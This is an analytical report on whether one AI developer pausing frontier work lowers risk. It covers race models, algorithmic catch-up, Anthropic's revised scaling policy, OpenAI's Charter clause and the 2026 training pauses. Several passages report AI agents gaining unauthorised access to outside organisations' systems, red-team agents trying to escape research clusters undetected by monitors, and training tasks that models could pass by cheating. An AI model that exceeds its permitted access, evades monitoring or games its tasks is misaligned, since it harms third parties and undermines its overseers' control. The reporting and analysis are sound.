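In his comparison, Gan makes the debatable assumption that the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers, so five developers at half speed are no more dangerous than two at that speed. He also tried assuming that each developer adds a fixed amount of danger. Competitive pressure then peaks at three developers and declines beyond that, so each may slow down as the industry grows. Total risk still rose with every developer he added, from one up to five.

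The race would also end, with no speed limit and no developer leaving, if every developer published its capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead, so each would have a one-third chance of the prize whatever it did. Each would also bear the full danger of its own research, because that research would advance everyone's systems. Gan finds that they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. He describes this as an ideal that real releases fall short of. Companies publish late and keep some work private, so they can still gain a head start, and anything they publish also reaches foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out.

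### What the model leaves out

In Gan's model, each developer chooses a research share once and keeps it, so one that stops can never start again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses may resume. If rivals thought a stopped developer might return, they would have more reason to keep up their pace and extend their lead. Real companies also watch each other and adjust, while developers in Gan's model can only make their best response to a share that never changes.

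The model may also understate how much good a developer can do by dropping out. Its main calculations hold safety research at 5 percent of compute and assume that what one developer learns protects only its own systems. Carlsmith expects a company that leaves the race to have more resources for safety work and to share the results. If those results made rivals' systems safer, one developer's stopping would reduce the danger by more than 14 points even if nobody else slowed down.

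The model includes money only through the prize and the value of the business at the end. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that at least 73 percent of one frontier developer's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its 2026 accounts. If such a company stopped research, it would have a great deal of capacity to sell, and the income might pay for the stop until its models became outdated. The model leaves out that income. It also assumes that the stopped developer's compute keeps doubling every six months, which would be hard to finance once investors saw the developer falling behind.

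Gan assumes that rivals keep the chips they already have and gain none from the developer that stops. If that developer sold all its chips to them in equal shares, and they kept using half of their compute for research, they would finish in about month 16 instead of month 18 by his formula. A developer that stops alone could therefore speed up the systems it meant to delay if its hardware goes to competitors.

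The results also depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can check yet. If a head start counted half as much toward winning the prize, three racing developers would cut research to 8 percent and the risk of catastrophe would be 49 percent instead of 75. If it counted twice as much, they would go to the 95 percent limit and the risk would be 81 percent. In all these cases, a common rule reduces danger far more than racing developers do on their own, and that comparison is more reliable than the exact percentages.

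### Catching up with better algorithms

Gan assumes that developers start level, but real developers have very different amounts of compute. A developer that is far behind can still overtake one that has stopped, because algorithms keep improving. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, and the leader has R times as much compute as its rival, the rival matches the leader's last system after log R ÷ log g years. Carlsmith estimates that a rival with a tenth of the compute would take a little over two years, based on a g of about 2.8. The uncertainty in g gives a range of 1.4 to 3.9 years.

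| Yearly gain in efficiency | Rival with a tenth of the compute | Rival with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.1 years |

Published estimates cover this whole range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the gain at roughly two to six times a year, based on a 2024 study. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates between three and four times, one of them a guess by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. These estimates are close, but they mostly concern pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text, and largely miss post-training, the later phase in which developers now teach models to reason through problems.

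*The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field's growth, gives a best guess of about ten times a year for algorithmic progress, including post-training. The 80 percent interval runs from 2 to 50, and the writer says the guess might change from one day to the next. The data are poor because companies rarely disclose how much compute they used and benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Published figures for pre-training alone run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. One critic argued that an earlier estimate by the same writer might be as much as nine times too fast.

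For a rival trying to match an existing system, the most relevant measure is how fast the compute needed to reach that system's level of capability falls. Researchers estimate this directly by picking a level of capability and looking for models that reach it with less compute than any before them, as in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies this method to scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It estimates that the compute needed might fall 60-fold per year, halving about every two months. This figure is an average over several levels of capability, with weights that its author chose by judgement.

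On the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one commenter thought 60 times a year was too high but three times a year was too low for catching up. The lower estimates leave out distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The comments also mention measured gains of 16 to 26 times a year at three levels of capability. At those rates, a rival with a tenth of the compute would catch up in about nine or ten months.

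In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on whether governments will still be able to restrain AI in future, Barnett (2026) gives the range of estimates as 3 to 60 times a year. A high rate supports his case that governments should act soon, but his range also includes the more cautious estimates.

The simple formula may also be wrong for small rivals. In experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in small training runs and 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. If the best innovations pay off mainly at large scale, a rival with a tenth of the compute gets less benefit from them than the leader did. The researchers attributed 88 percent of the efficiency gains they measured between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations of this kind. But they had to extrapolate from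 runs about 100,000 times smaller than those at the frontier, and they did not test the effect of better training data, which Epoch AI's essay treats as another main source of progress. At their estimated efficiency gain of 2.23 times a year, the simple formula implies that a rival with a tenth of the compute would catch up in about 2.9 years.

Distillation can help rivals catch up. An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training compute. A developer that stops training but keeps selling access to its best model gives rivals something to copy, so how it stops may affect how long its lead lasts. Rivals can also buy more chips. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If a rival's compute grew at that rate and its efficiency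 tripled each year, it would take about ten months to match a leader that had stopped with ten times the rival's present compute.

These estimates may already be out of date for the leading companies. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic's internal research. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to the use of AI in research. Faster improvement on benchmarks doesn't translate directly into a yearly gain in efficiency, but it suggests that gains at the frontier have sped up.

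Rivals will not necessarily share in those gains. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had removed details from METR's report partly because they could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If companies keep their best methods secret, a developer that is far behind has to rediscover or steal them, so catching up takes longer.

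If one company stops and four continue, a distant rival may catch up with the one that stopped, but it will not have taken the lead, because the other four will have moved on. Better algorithms therefore erode the stopped developer's position without giving any one competitor control. The danger is greater when all the leading developers stop together under a rule that does not bind some outsider. In Gan's main case, the common rule makes them finish 51 months later than they would by racing, and after 40 months they have covered only about 7 percent of the distance between the two milestones. Even if efficiency only doubled each year, an outsider that began with a tenth of their compute would nearly catch up by then.

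Gan allows for such an outsider by limiting the delay to 12 months, the time a rival with a tenth of the compute would need to catch up at a tenfold yearly gain. Under the best common rule within that limit, developers use 7.7 percent of their compute for research and finish in month 30. The risk of catastrophe is then 47 percent, compared with 6 percent if there is no time limit.

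## Whether stopping hands control to a less careful developer

The usual objection to stopping alone is that it hands control of AI to somebody worse. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. The other developers continue.
2. One of them takes the lead.
3. The new leader is less careful than the developer that stopped, or would do more harm with the same power.
4. Its lead becomes a decisive advantage.

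The claims that a rival will take over and that it will be worse are about who holds power, and only the claim that a lead becomes decisive is about how concentrated power is. Whether other developers continue matters to both questions.

The objection that stopping hands control to a less careful developer is weaker than it looks as an argument about concentration. If a lead in AI turns into a decisive advantage, then the developer deciding whether to stop could also gain that advantage by continuing, and one company would still hold power that nobody could check. Unless stopping also gives the new leader a longer lead, the objection depends on the new leader being worse.

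Someone who mainly fears loss of control doesn't need the claim about decisive advantage, because a careless developer that never dominates its competitors could still build a system that escapes everyone's control.

### Whether rivals carry on and take the lead

Many people in the industry expect rivals to carry on if one developer stops. Axios reported in July 2026 that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international framework for slowing development. The signatories wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) warns that a company pausing alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. The outcome is slightly better in Gan's model, because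 rivals slow down a little and the stopped developer's own systems no longer add to the danger.

If one developer stops alone, the lead changes only if that developer was in front. The runner-up then takes over, however cautious or reckless it is. Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, that after a lone pause "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This leaves out a step, because the fastest remaining developers would set the pace, and they would have the weakest protections only if neglecting safety had helped make them fast. That is plausible, since safety work takes staff and chips away from other research, but Anthropic offered no evidence for it.

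### Whether the new leader is worse

Public evidence doesn't clearly show which leading companies are more careful. Anthropic (2026) noted in the post announcing its new policy that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own first version. Security failures have also affected more than one company. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

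A developer can be more careful than its rivals and still be unsafe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic (alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), has said that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. If he is right, replacing Anthropic with a somewhat less careful leading developer might raise the risk only slightly.

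Some people who favour a lone pause go further and claim that the leader's identity hardly matters. They argue that if AI systems can solve the alignment problem themselves, any leader will use them to do it, because no company wants to lose control of its own systems, and that if the problem is very hard, every leader will fail. They overlook the cases in between. If alignment takes six months of extra work, which one developer would do and another would skip, it matters a great deal which of them leads.

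In an example from Carlsmith, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if one country builds superintelligence first and 60 percent if its rival does. If the rival is certain to continue, the country has a strong reason to race, because finishing first lowers the risk by ten percentage points and leads to a world it prefers.

The example assumes that only the first project to finish can cause the catastrophe. Carlsmith also considers that a second project could add its own danger, because the two could fail in different ways. The table applies his figures to this case, assuming that a country that continues always finishes first and that its rival always builds superintelligence too.

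| How the dangers combine | Extinction risk if the country continues | Extinction risk if it stops | Stopping is better if a rival-led world is worth more than this share of one it leads itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first project to finish is dangerous | 50% | 60% | 125% |
| Both are dangerous, and the safer one fails only in cases where the other fails too | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Both are dangerous and fail independently | 80% | 60% | 50% |

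If the projects fail independently, humanity survives only when both turn out safe, which happens 20 percent of the time. If the more careful project stops, the chance of survival doubles, even though the more dangerous project is left in the lead. Racing would then be justified only if a country thought a rival-led world less than half as good as one it led itself. Real projects use similar methods, so their failures would probably overlap. The argument for staying in the race therefore depends on how much a careful developer's risk replaces a careless one's and how much it adds to it. In Gan's model, every developer adds to the total hazard.

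A successor can also be worse because of what it would do with power. It could be excellent at controlling its systems and use them to serve its own executives. Outsiders would need to know who inside the company could refuse an order and who could stop it from outside. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that every developer should answer both questions publicly. They write that at most laboratories today, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but can't stop anything. A developer with so few external checks has little basis for claiming that it can be trusted with power and its rivals cannot.

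### Whether the lead becomes decisive

Patell and Guest's doubts about decisive advantage apply here too, as does the argument that it would take a sudden jump in capability. *Extreme power concentration*, a LessWrong essay, identifies two forces that could produce such an advantage: AI replacing human labour, and runaway AI research that gives one developer a decisive lead. Its author treats the first as the main force, and assumes for the sake of argument that whoever operates an AI system can control it.

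That assumption is a problem for the objection to stopping alone. A developer so careless that it loses control of its AI doesn't gain a decisive advantage, because its systems no longer do what it wants. The successor most likely to seize lasting power is one competent enough to control its systems and unscrupulous enough to use them. The less careful successor and the one more dangerous with power are therefore different developers.

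How long a lead must be to matter depends on how fast AI research is going. Anthropic's policy gives special treatment to models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. At that speed, a six-month lead equals a year of progress at the earlier rate, which is a large commercial advantage but may fall well short of military dominance. In Davidson's fast forecast, the same lead would equal more than four years of progress at the earlier rate.

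Staying ahead to keep a worse developer from taking the lead also has dangers. Patell and Guest argue that adversaries who see American AI development as a severe threat may become more likely to take extreme preventive action, even if AI cannot shift the balance of power dramatically. Observers abroad may think that a company racing to prevent others from gaining a decisive advantage is seeking one itself.

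### Anthropic's changed pause policy

Anthropic accepted much of this objection when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under the first version, published in September 2023, the company would introduce stricter safeguards as its models reached specified levels of dangerous capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to pause training temporarily if its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the old commitment as one to pause both development and deployment. The new version, in force from 24 February, dropped the commitment to pause.

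Anthropic now separates the steps it will take regardless of what other developers do from those it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Its promises to delay depend on its competitors, as the table shows. A "highly capable" model here is one that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic's working test for this is the two-years-in-one measure.

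| Situation | What Anthropic has committed to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, delaying as needed |
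| A competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Several developers are level and at least one has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The last row follows from the other three. In this report's terms, Anthropic now promises to burn a lead but not to drop out. The policy sets no minimum length for a "significant" lead, and Anthropic judges for itself whether it has such a lead.

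Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* made the trigger more precise and harder to reach. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that AI would have to double the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. The July version added that steady progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic also said that it remained free to pause in any circumstances and "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its commitments did not cover, which leaves the decision to the company.

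The policy makes it harder for Anthropic to use competitors' risks as an excuse. If the company decides to go ahead largely because other developers' models pose similar risks, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose members hold no shares in the company, must both approve, whereas in other cases the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer can approve the risk report themselves.

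Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, tests had not clearly shown when a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they posed little risk, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Stronger models were available before longer laboratory trials ended. Second, governments had been slow to act on AI safety. Third, Anthropic doubted that any company could implement the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

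The last reason explains why Anthropic might have found the old pledge unworkable. If no company can build the required protection alone, a promise not to continue without it could turn into an indefinite stop. Anthropic considered defining the future safeguards loosely enough to make them easy to meet, but rejected this because it would defeat the purpose. The uncertainty of the tests is a weaker reason for dropping the pledge, because a cautious developer could equally conclude that it should stop until it had better tests.

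In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky (2026) took significant responsibility for the change. He wrote that the policy had always allowed the company to revise its key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepted that people could easily have believed Anthropic was committing to pause alone, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

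In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to account. He argued that a policy the company can rewrite whenever it stops agreeing with it does not count as a commitment. Another critic thought Anthropic had broken a promise on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what, or who had made plans because of it. He also noted that an earlier report of his had recommended escape clauses for cases where a developer without similar commitments was close to building a more capable model.

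People also disagreed about what the company should do instead. A defender of the new policy said the old approach had relied on governments turning company commitments into law. Since that now looked very unlikely, he thought it made sense to rely on publishing risks and having outsiders review them. A critic replied that political will depends partly on what developers say, so Anthropic should tell the public loudly that a pause is possible and desirable. In June, Anthropic partly did this by calling for a coordinated pause, but it did not commit to stopping first.

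Under the old policy, Anthropic could change the rules before they forced it to stop, and it did. The episode is therefore little evidence of whether one company stopping alone would work, but it shows how hard it is for a company to commit in advance to falling behind its competitors.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

OpenAI made a different kind of promise in its 2018 Charter. The company feared that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) might become a race with no time for safety precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

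This is a voluntary stop that concentrates power on purpose. As in the earlier example where the second-placed developer takes the leader's whole share, the market becomes more concentrated than it would after an exit that benefits every rival. The stop also speeds up the assisted project. By Gan's formula, if one of three evenly matched developers gave all its chips to a rival, and both remaining developers kept spending half their compute on research, the assisted rival would finish in about month 14, nearly four months before the other. It would win the commercial prize about 57 percent of the time, and much more often if the first to finish always won.

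The clause in OpenAI's Charter directly addresses the fear that a less careful developer will take over. A company that simply stops has no say in who leads, while OpenAI would choose which project to strengthen, though it might choose badly. The Charter left the details to case-by-case agreements and gave nobody outside OpenAI the job of deciding whether a rival was value-aligned or close enough to success. Each developer tends to think itself the most careful, which would make it hard for OpenAI to recognise such a rival.

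It is uncertain whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by the clause. When Altman supported Amodei's call to slow the industry in September 2026, he committed OpenAI to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, as Anthropic had done. Under that arrangement, the two companies keep competing under closer scrutiny, rather than one helping the other to finish first.

### The case for stopping anyway

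A company that stops alone might do good by raising the alarm. Giving up a leading position shows that it takes its own warnings seriously, because it loses so much by doing so. After Anthropic called for a coordinated pause in June 2026, a forum essay urged it to go first. The writer wanted a three-month halt to capabilities work, with outside verification, all resources moved to safety research, and an invitation to other developers to join. The writer argued that this would put great pressure on Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who had both said roughly that they would stop if others did.

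A partial precedent came in April 2026, when Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, an unreleased model, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios, the news pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. But Anthropic had only withheld a model it had already built, which is a much smaller sacrifice than no longer building models. The government's reaction also complicates Carlsmith's claim that dropping out does little to concentrate power. One developer stopping doesn't create a veto over AI development, but it can lead to one if it frightens a government into requiring licenses.

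Sceptics doubted that an announcement alone would have such an effect. For April Fools' Day 2026, a forum user wrote a mock news story in which Anthropic paused training, lost most of its market value and prompted several countries to issue a joint statement. One commenter objected that Anthropic published no convincing evidence of danger in the story. He argued that a pause has failed if journalists have to ask why the company paused. He compared it to the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman in 2023, which the directors never justified to the public's satisfaction.

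Another commenter described what he considered a more competent pause. Anthropic would spend about half of a two-month lead trying every fix it could find, then announce an indefinite pause with a month left. It would have outside testing bodies review its evidence that no known technique solved the problem, present that evidence to the other developers, and only then ask Congress to make everyone stop. The story's author conceded that governments would react more slowly than he had imagined and put the chance of adequate legislation below one half, but still thought a pause would be a major event. The critics have the stronger argument about method, since a rival has little reason to stop over a danger it has not seen. Their version also shows that a developer can plan to spend part of its lead looking for fixes and then drop out if they fail.

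A company may also be able to pause alone only once. In the debate over the June essay, a commenter described a lone pause as irreversible and very unlikely to spread worldwide. A short, announced pause is a smaller sacrifice and could end on schedule, but a company that resumed work after three months with nothing changed would probably find it harder to persuade people of the danger again.

Another reason to stop is to do more safety research, but the two sides disagree about whether stopping would allow it. Carlsmith expects a company outside the race to do more, whereas Anthropic's policy statement predicts that responsible developers who paused would lose the ability to do it. Both could be right about different kinds of work. Research on how to test or monitor existing models doesn't need the newest system, but research on how the most capable models deceive their testers may well need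 it. A company that stopped would also need income to pay for chips, and one sceptic expected Anthropic's safety research to collapse once it could no longer afford them.

Gan's model gives some support to the hope that a company can ease the pressure on its rivals by stopping, though the rivals in the model keep most of their speed. They might slow down more if the company that stopped were the one they feared most, or if they depended on copying its work.

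Refusing to take part on moral grounds is the one reason for stopping that doesn't depend on what others do. The executive director of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development, has argued that every actor has a moral duty not to advance dangerous capabilities, even though a universal pause followed by agreed safety standards would be better. On this view, it is wrong to build a dangerous system even if somebody else will build it anyway. Critics can reply that if careful developers stop while reckless ones continue, those who stop keep a clear conscience but leave others at greater risk. Critics would have to show that the developers who continue are more dangerous, and their objection has more force against people who judge only by outcomes than against people who believe they have no right to impose certain risks.

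### Ceding ground to China

The same objection applies to countries. Axios reported that American laboratories and policymakers feared a unilateral slowdown would let China take the lead, as Chinese companies were already using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to close the gap. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Amodei called for the industry to slow down, but believed that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limited how far democracies could slow. He thought the more ambitious forms of global agreement were unlikely.

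A country loses less of its lead when one company stops than when all of them do. Suppose that the best American developer is six months ahead of the best Chinese one, and the second-best American developer is one month behind the first. If the leading company stops, the American lead shrinks to five months. If every American company stops, the lead is gone in six months, or sooner if algorithms or chips leak. Fear of China is therefore a much better argument against a national stop than against one company stopping, unless the other American companies are far behind the leader.

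One participant in the forum debates argued that the United States should keep its lead for safety reasons. He argued that the closer the race with China is when AI becomes extremely powerful, the less time either country will have for alignment work and the less able either will be to pause when it matters most. He favoured an international agreement but opposed an early American pause without one, which he compared to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons while Russia and China kept theirs. He thought small unilateral steps were reasonable if they left a deterrent in place.

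Another participant listed ways this could turn out wrong. China might gain a large enough lead to have more time for safety than either country had before. It might slow down too, either because it relaxed or because it had depended on copying American models and smuggling American chips. The original commenter accepted that copying mattered, but expected the gap to close anyway and most of the slowdown to come early, when it would do less good. PauseAI US's director put more weight on copying and thought that even a unilateral American pause would make the world safer, since competitors would need longer to produce the same insights on their own.

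Carlsmith worries that ceding ground could let authoritarian states gain permanent military and economic dominance, and he thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off. Some dismiss it because they think permanent authoritarianism is nowhere near as bad as extinction. Others doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence, so they think it makes no difference which government builds it. He doesn't think either reason justifies ignoring the problem.

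Carlsmith's own premise weakens the objection. He assumes that in some realistic scenarios humanity loses control and dies unless development slows substantially. Beating China gains nothing in those scenarios, because no government survives. Carlsmith says that people who accept that such scenarios exist but reject restraint are in effect planning to die in them. Concern about authoritarian dominance then counts only in the remaining scenarios, where somebody can control the technology.

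This reply works better for restraint that binds everyone than for a country that stops alone. Suppose permanent authoritarian rule is half as bad as extinction, and an American stop raises its probability by ten percentage points. The stop is then worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than five points. An agreement that also held back China might achieve that. Without such an agreement, an American stop could reduce the danger only by removing American projects from the race, slowing rivals that copy them, or persuading China to follow. If a single American company stopped, it would have less effect on both probabilities, because its domestic competitors would preserve most of the national lead and most of the danger.

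## What the pauses of 2026 show

When Anthropic declined in June 2026 to pause alone, it warned that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", as Quartz (2026) reported. Over the next six months OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each held back some of their own work. These pauses are a first, weak test of that warning, because they were short and partial, several overlapped, and no developer stopped competing. First place in the rankings changed that autumn, but it had been changing every couple of months for two years. In mid-November the two top-ranked models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had done most of the pausing.

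### What the companies stopped

Most of the halts affected reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good results. The halts at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer and in September followed incidents in which AI agents acted on outside computer systems without authorisation.

| Developer | What it stopped | For how long | What continued |
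|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research, customer products |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | As above |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the environments, some of which were still closed on 31 August | The rest of its reinforcement learning |
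| OpenAI, September | Training and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Security tests of its own defences |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra took its place on 17 November | Development of later versions |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model, and general release of new advanced models | At least six weeks, until January | Smaller-scale research, sale of existing models |

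OpenAI's second reason for its August halt was early evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, could find and exploit flaws in well-protected systems with little human help. On 7 August it said it would slow the model's release, possibly the first time a frontier developer had done so over cyber risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released Astra less than four weeks later, on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model came out of the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips.

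According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet right after the July break-in at Hugging Face. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. OpenAI said the new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued. After the largest run restarted, OpenAI was still holding back some small experimental runs, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

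The September halt was broader but ended sooner. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and it fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors. Outsiders have confirmed less. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

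Anthropic's August halt added to a reorganisation that had begun in the spring. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company froze all changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month in April because it was producing them faster than it could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than a tenth of the environments in use for faults such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and stopped developing most new product features. The freeze and the transfers came months before the incidents, so Anthropic had already been giving up some speed for safety. Nolan (2026), in Fortune, called Anthropic the second of the leading laboratories to reveal a pause in advanced training.

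Two of the year's delays affected release more than development. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. Holding back a finished model does little to slow a developer that can still use it in its own research.

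### How long the leads are

Whether a two-week halt matters depends on how far apart the developers are. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the top place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median holder kept it for about seven weeks. A developer overtaken seven weeks after releasing a model was at most seven weeks ahead on release day, judging only by published models. OpenAI's September halt lasted about a fifth of those seven weeks, and its two-week halt in August a little under a third. Anthropic's November delay, at six weeks, is nearly as long as the median stay at the top.

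Amodei described somewhat longer gaps when he announced that delay, writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He was explaining why six weeks was a real sacrifice, and short leads support that point. Because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, his estimate for Chinese models is also a rough guide to how far those open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

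An average lead of several months can include areas where there is no lead. On a test of office-style knowledge work that Artificial Analysis ran in October, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 1,678 points, while Google's newest model, which then ranked first overall, scored 1,609. The scores use the Elo system from chess, in which a 69-point gap means the stronger side should win about 60 percent of direct comparisons.

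One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, thought Chinese companies had begun to fall behind. He argued, without offering measurements, that OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models much harder to copy by distillation and that using AI in research was speeding both companies up. If he is right, American developers can delay longer without losing their lead than they could a year earlier.

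Gan's model suggests that pauses this short have only a small effect. If three developers are level and one finishes six weeks late, its chance of winning the commercial prize falls from 33 to about 31 percent. OpenAI's two-week and 11-day halts, added together and counted as pure delay, would lower its chance by a little over one percentage point. The loss would be much larger if the first to finish always won, but nobody could detect a change of one or two points from who topped the rankings that autumn.

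### The rankings during and after the halts

On 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. It scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, an average of several tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). That was level with OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and 23 points above Google's previous model outside its cheaper Flash series. OpenAI's pause can't explain the jump, although a rival catching up while OpenAI paused looks like the outcome Anthropic had warned about. OpenAI had stopped training only ten days before the announcement, and Google must have done nearly all the work on Argon before then.

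Google then went further ahead in late October, when its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place with 59 points on a new version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Scores on this version are not comparable with the old ones. Carbon lost the top place within three weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and a day later Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) placed Google's newest model, Neon, third with 61 points, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

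Which company leads also depends on the test. In October, Carbon came second to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents. In November, Neon scored 59 on that index, while Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 both scored 58. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* claims first place with a more exact score of 58.6, so Neon's lead over Anthropic's models is about half a point.

OpenAI's return to the top group seven weeks after its second halt suggests that the halts did it no lasting damage. Without them, though, it might have had a model like GPT-6.2 Astra some weeks earlier and kept Google out of first place altogether. It might also have kept training with weak safeguards, suffered a worse breach and had to stop for longer. There are too few cases for a statistical comparison to show what would have happened without the halts.

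Some effects of the pauses may not have appeared yet, because a developer's place in the rankings reflects training decisions it made months before. Altman said in August that the training then on hold would affect later releases, not the next model (Liu, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

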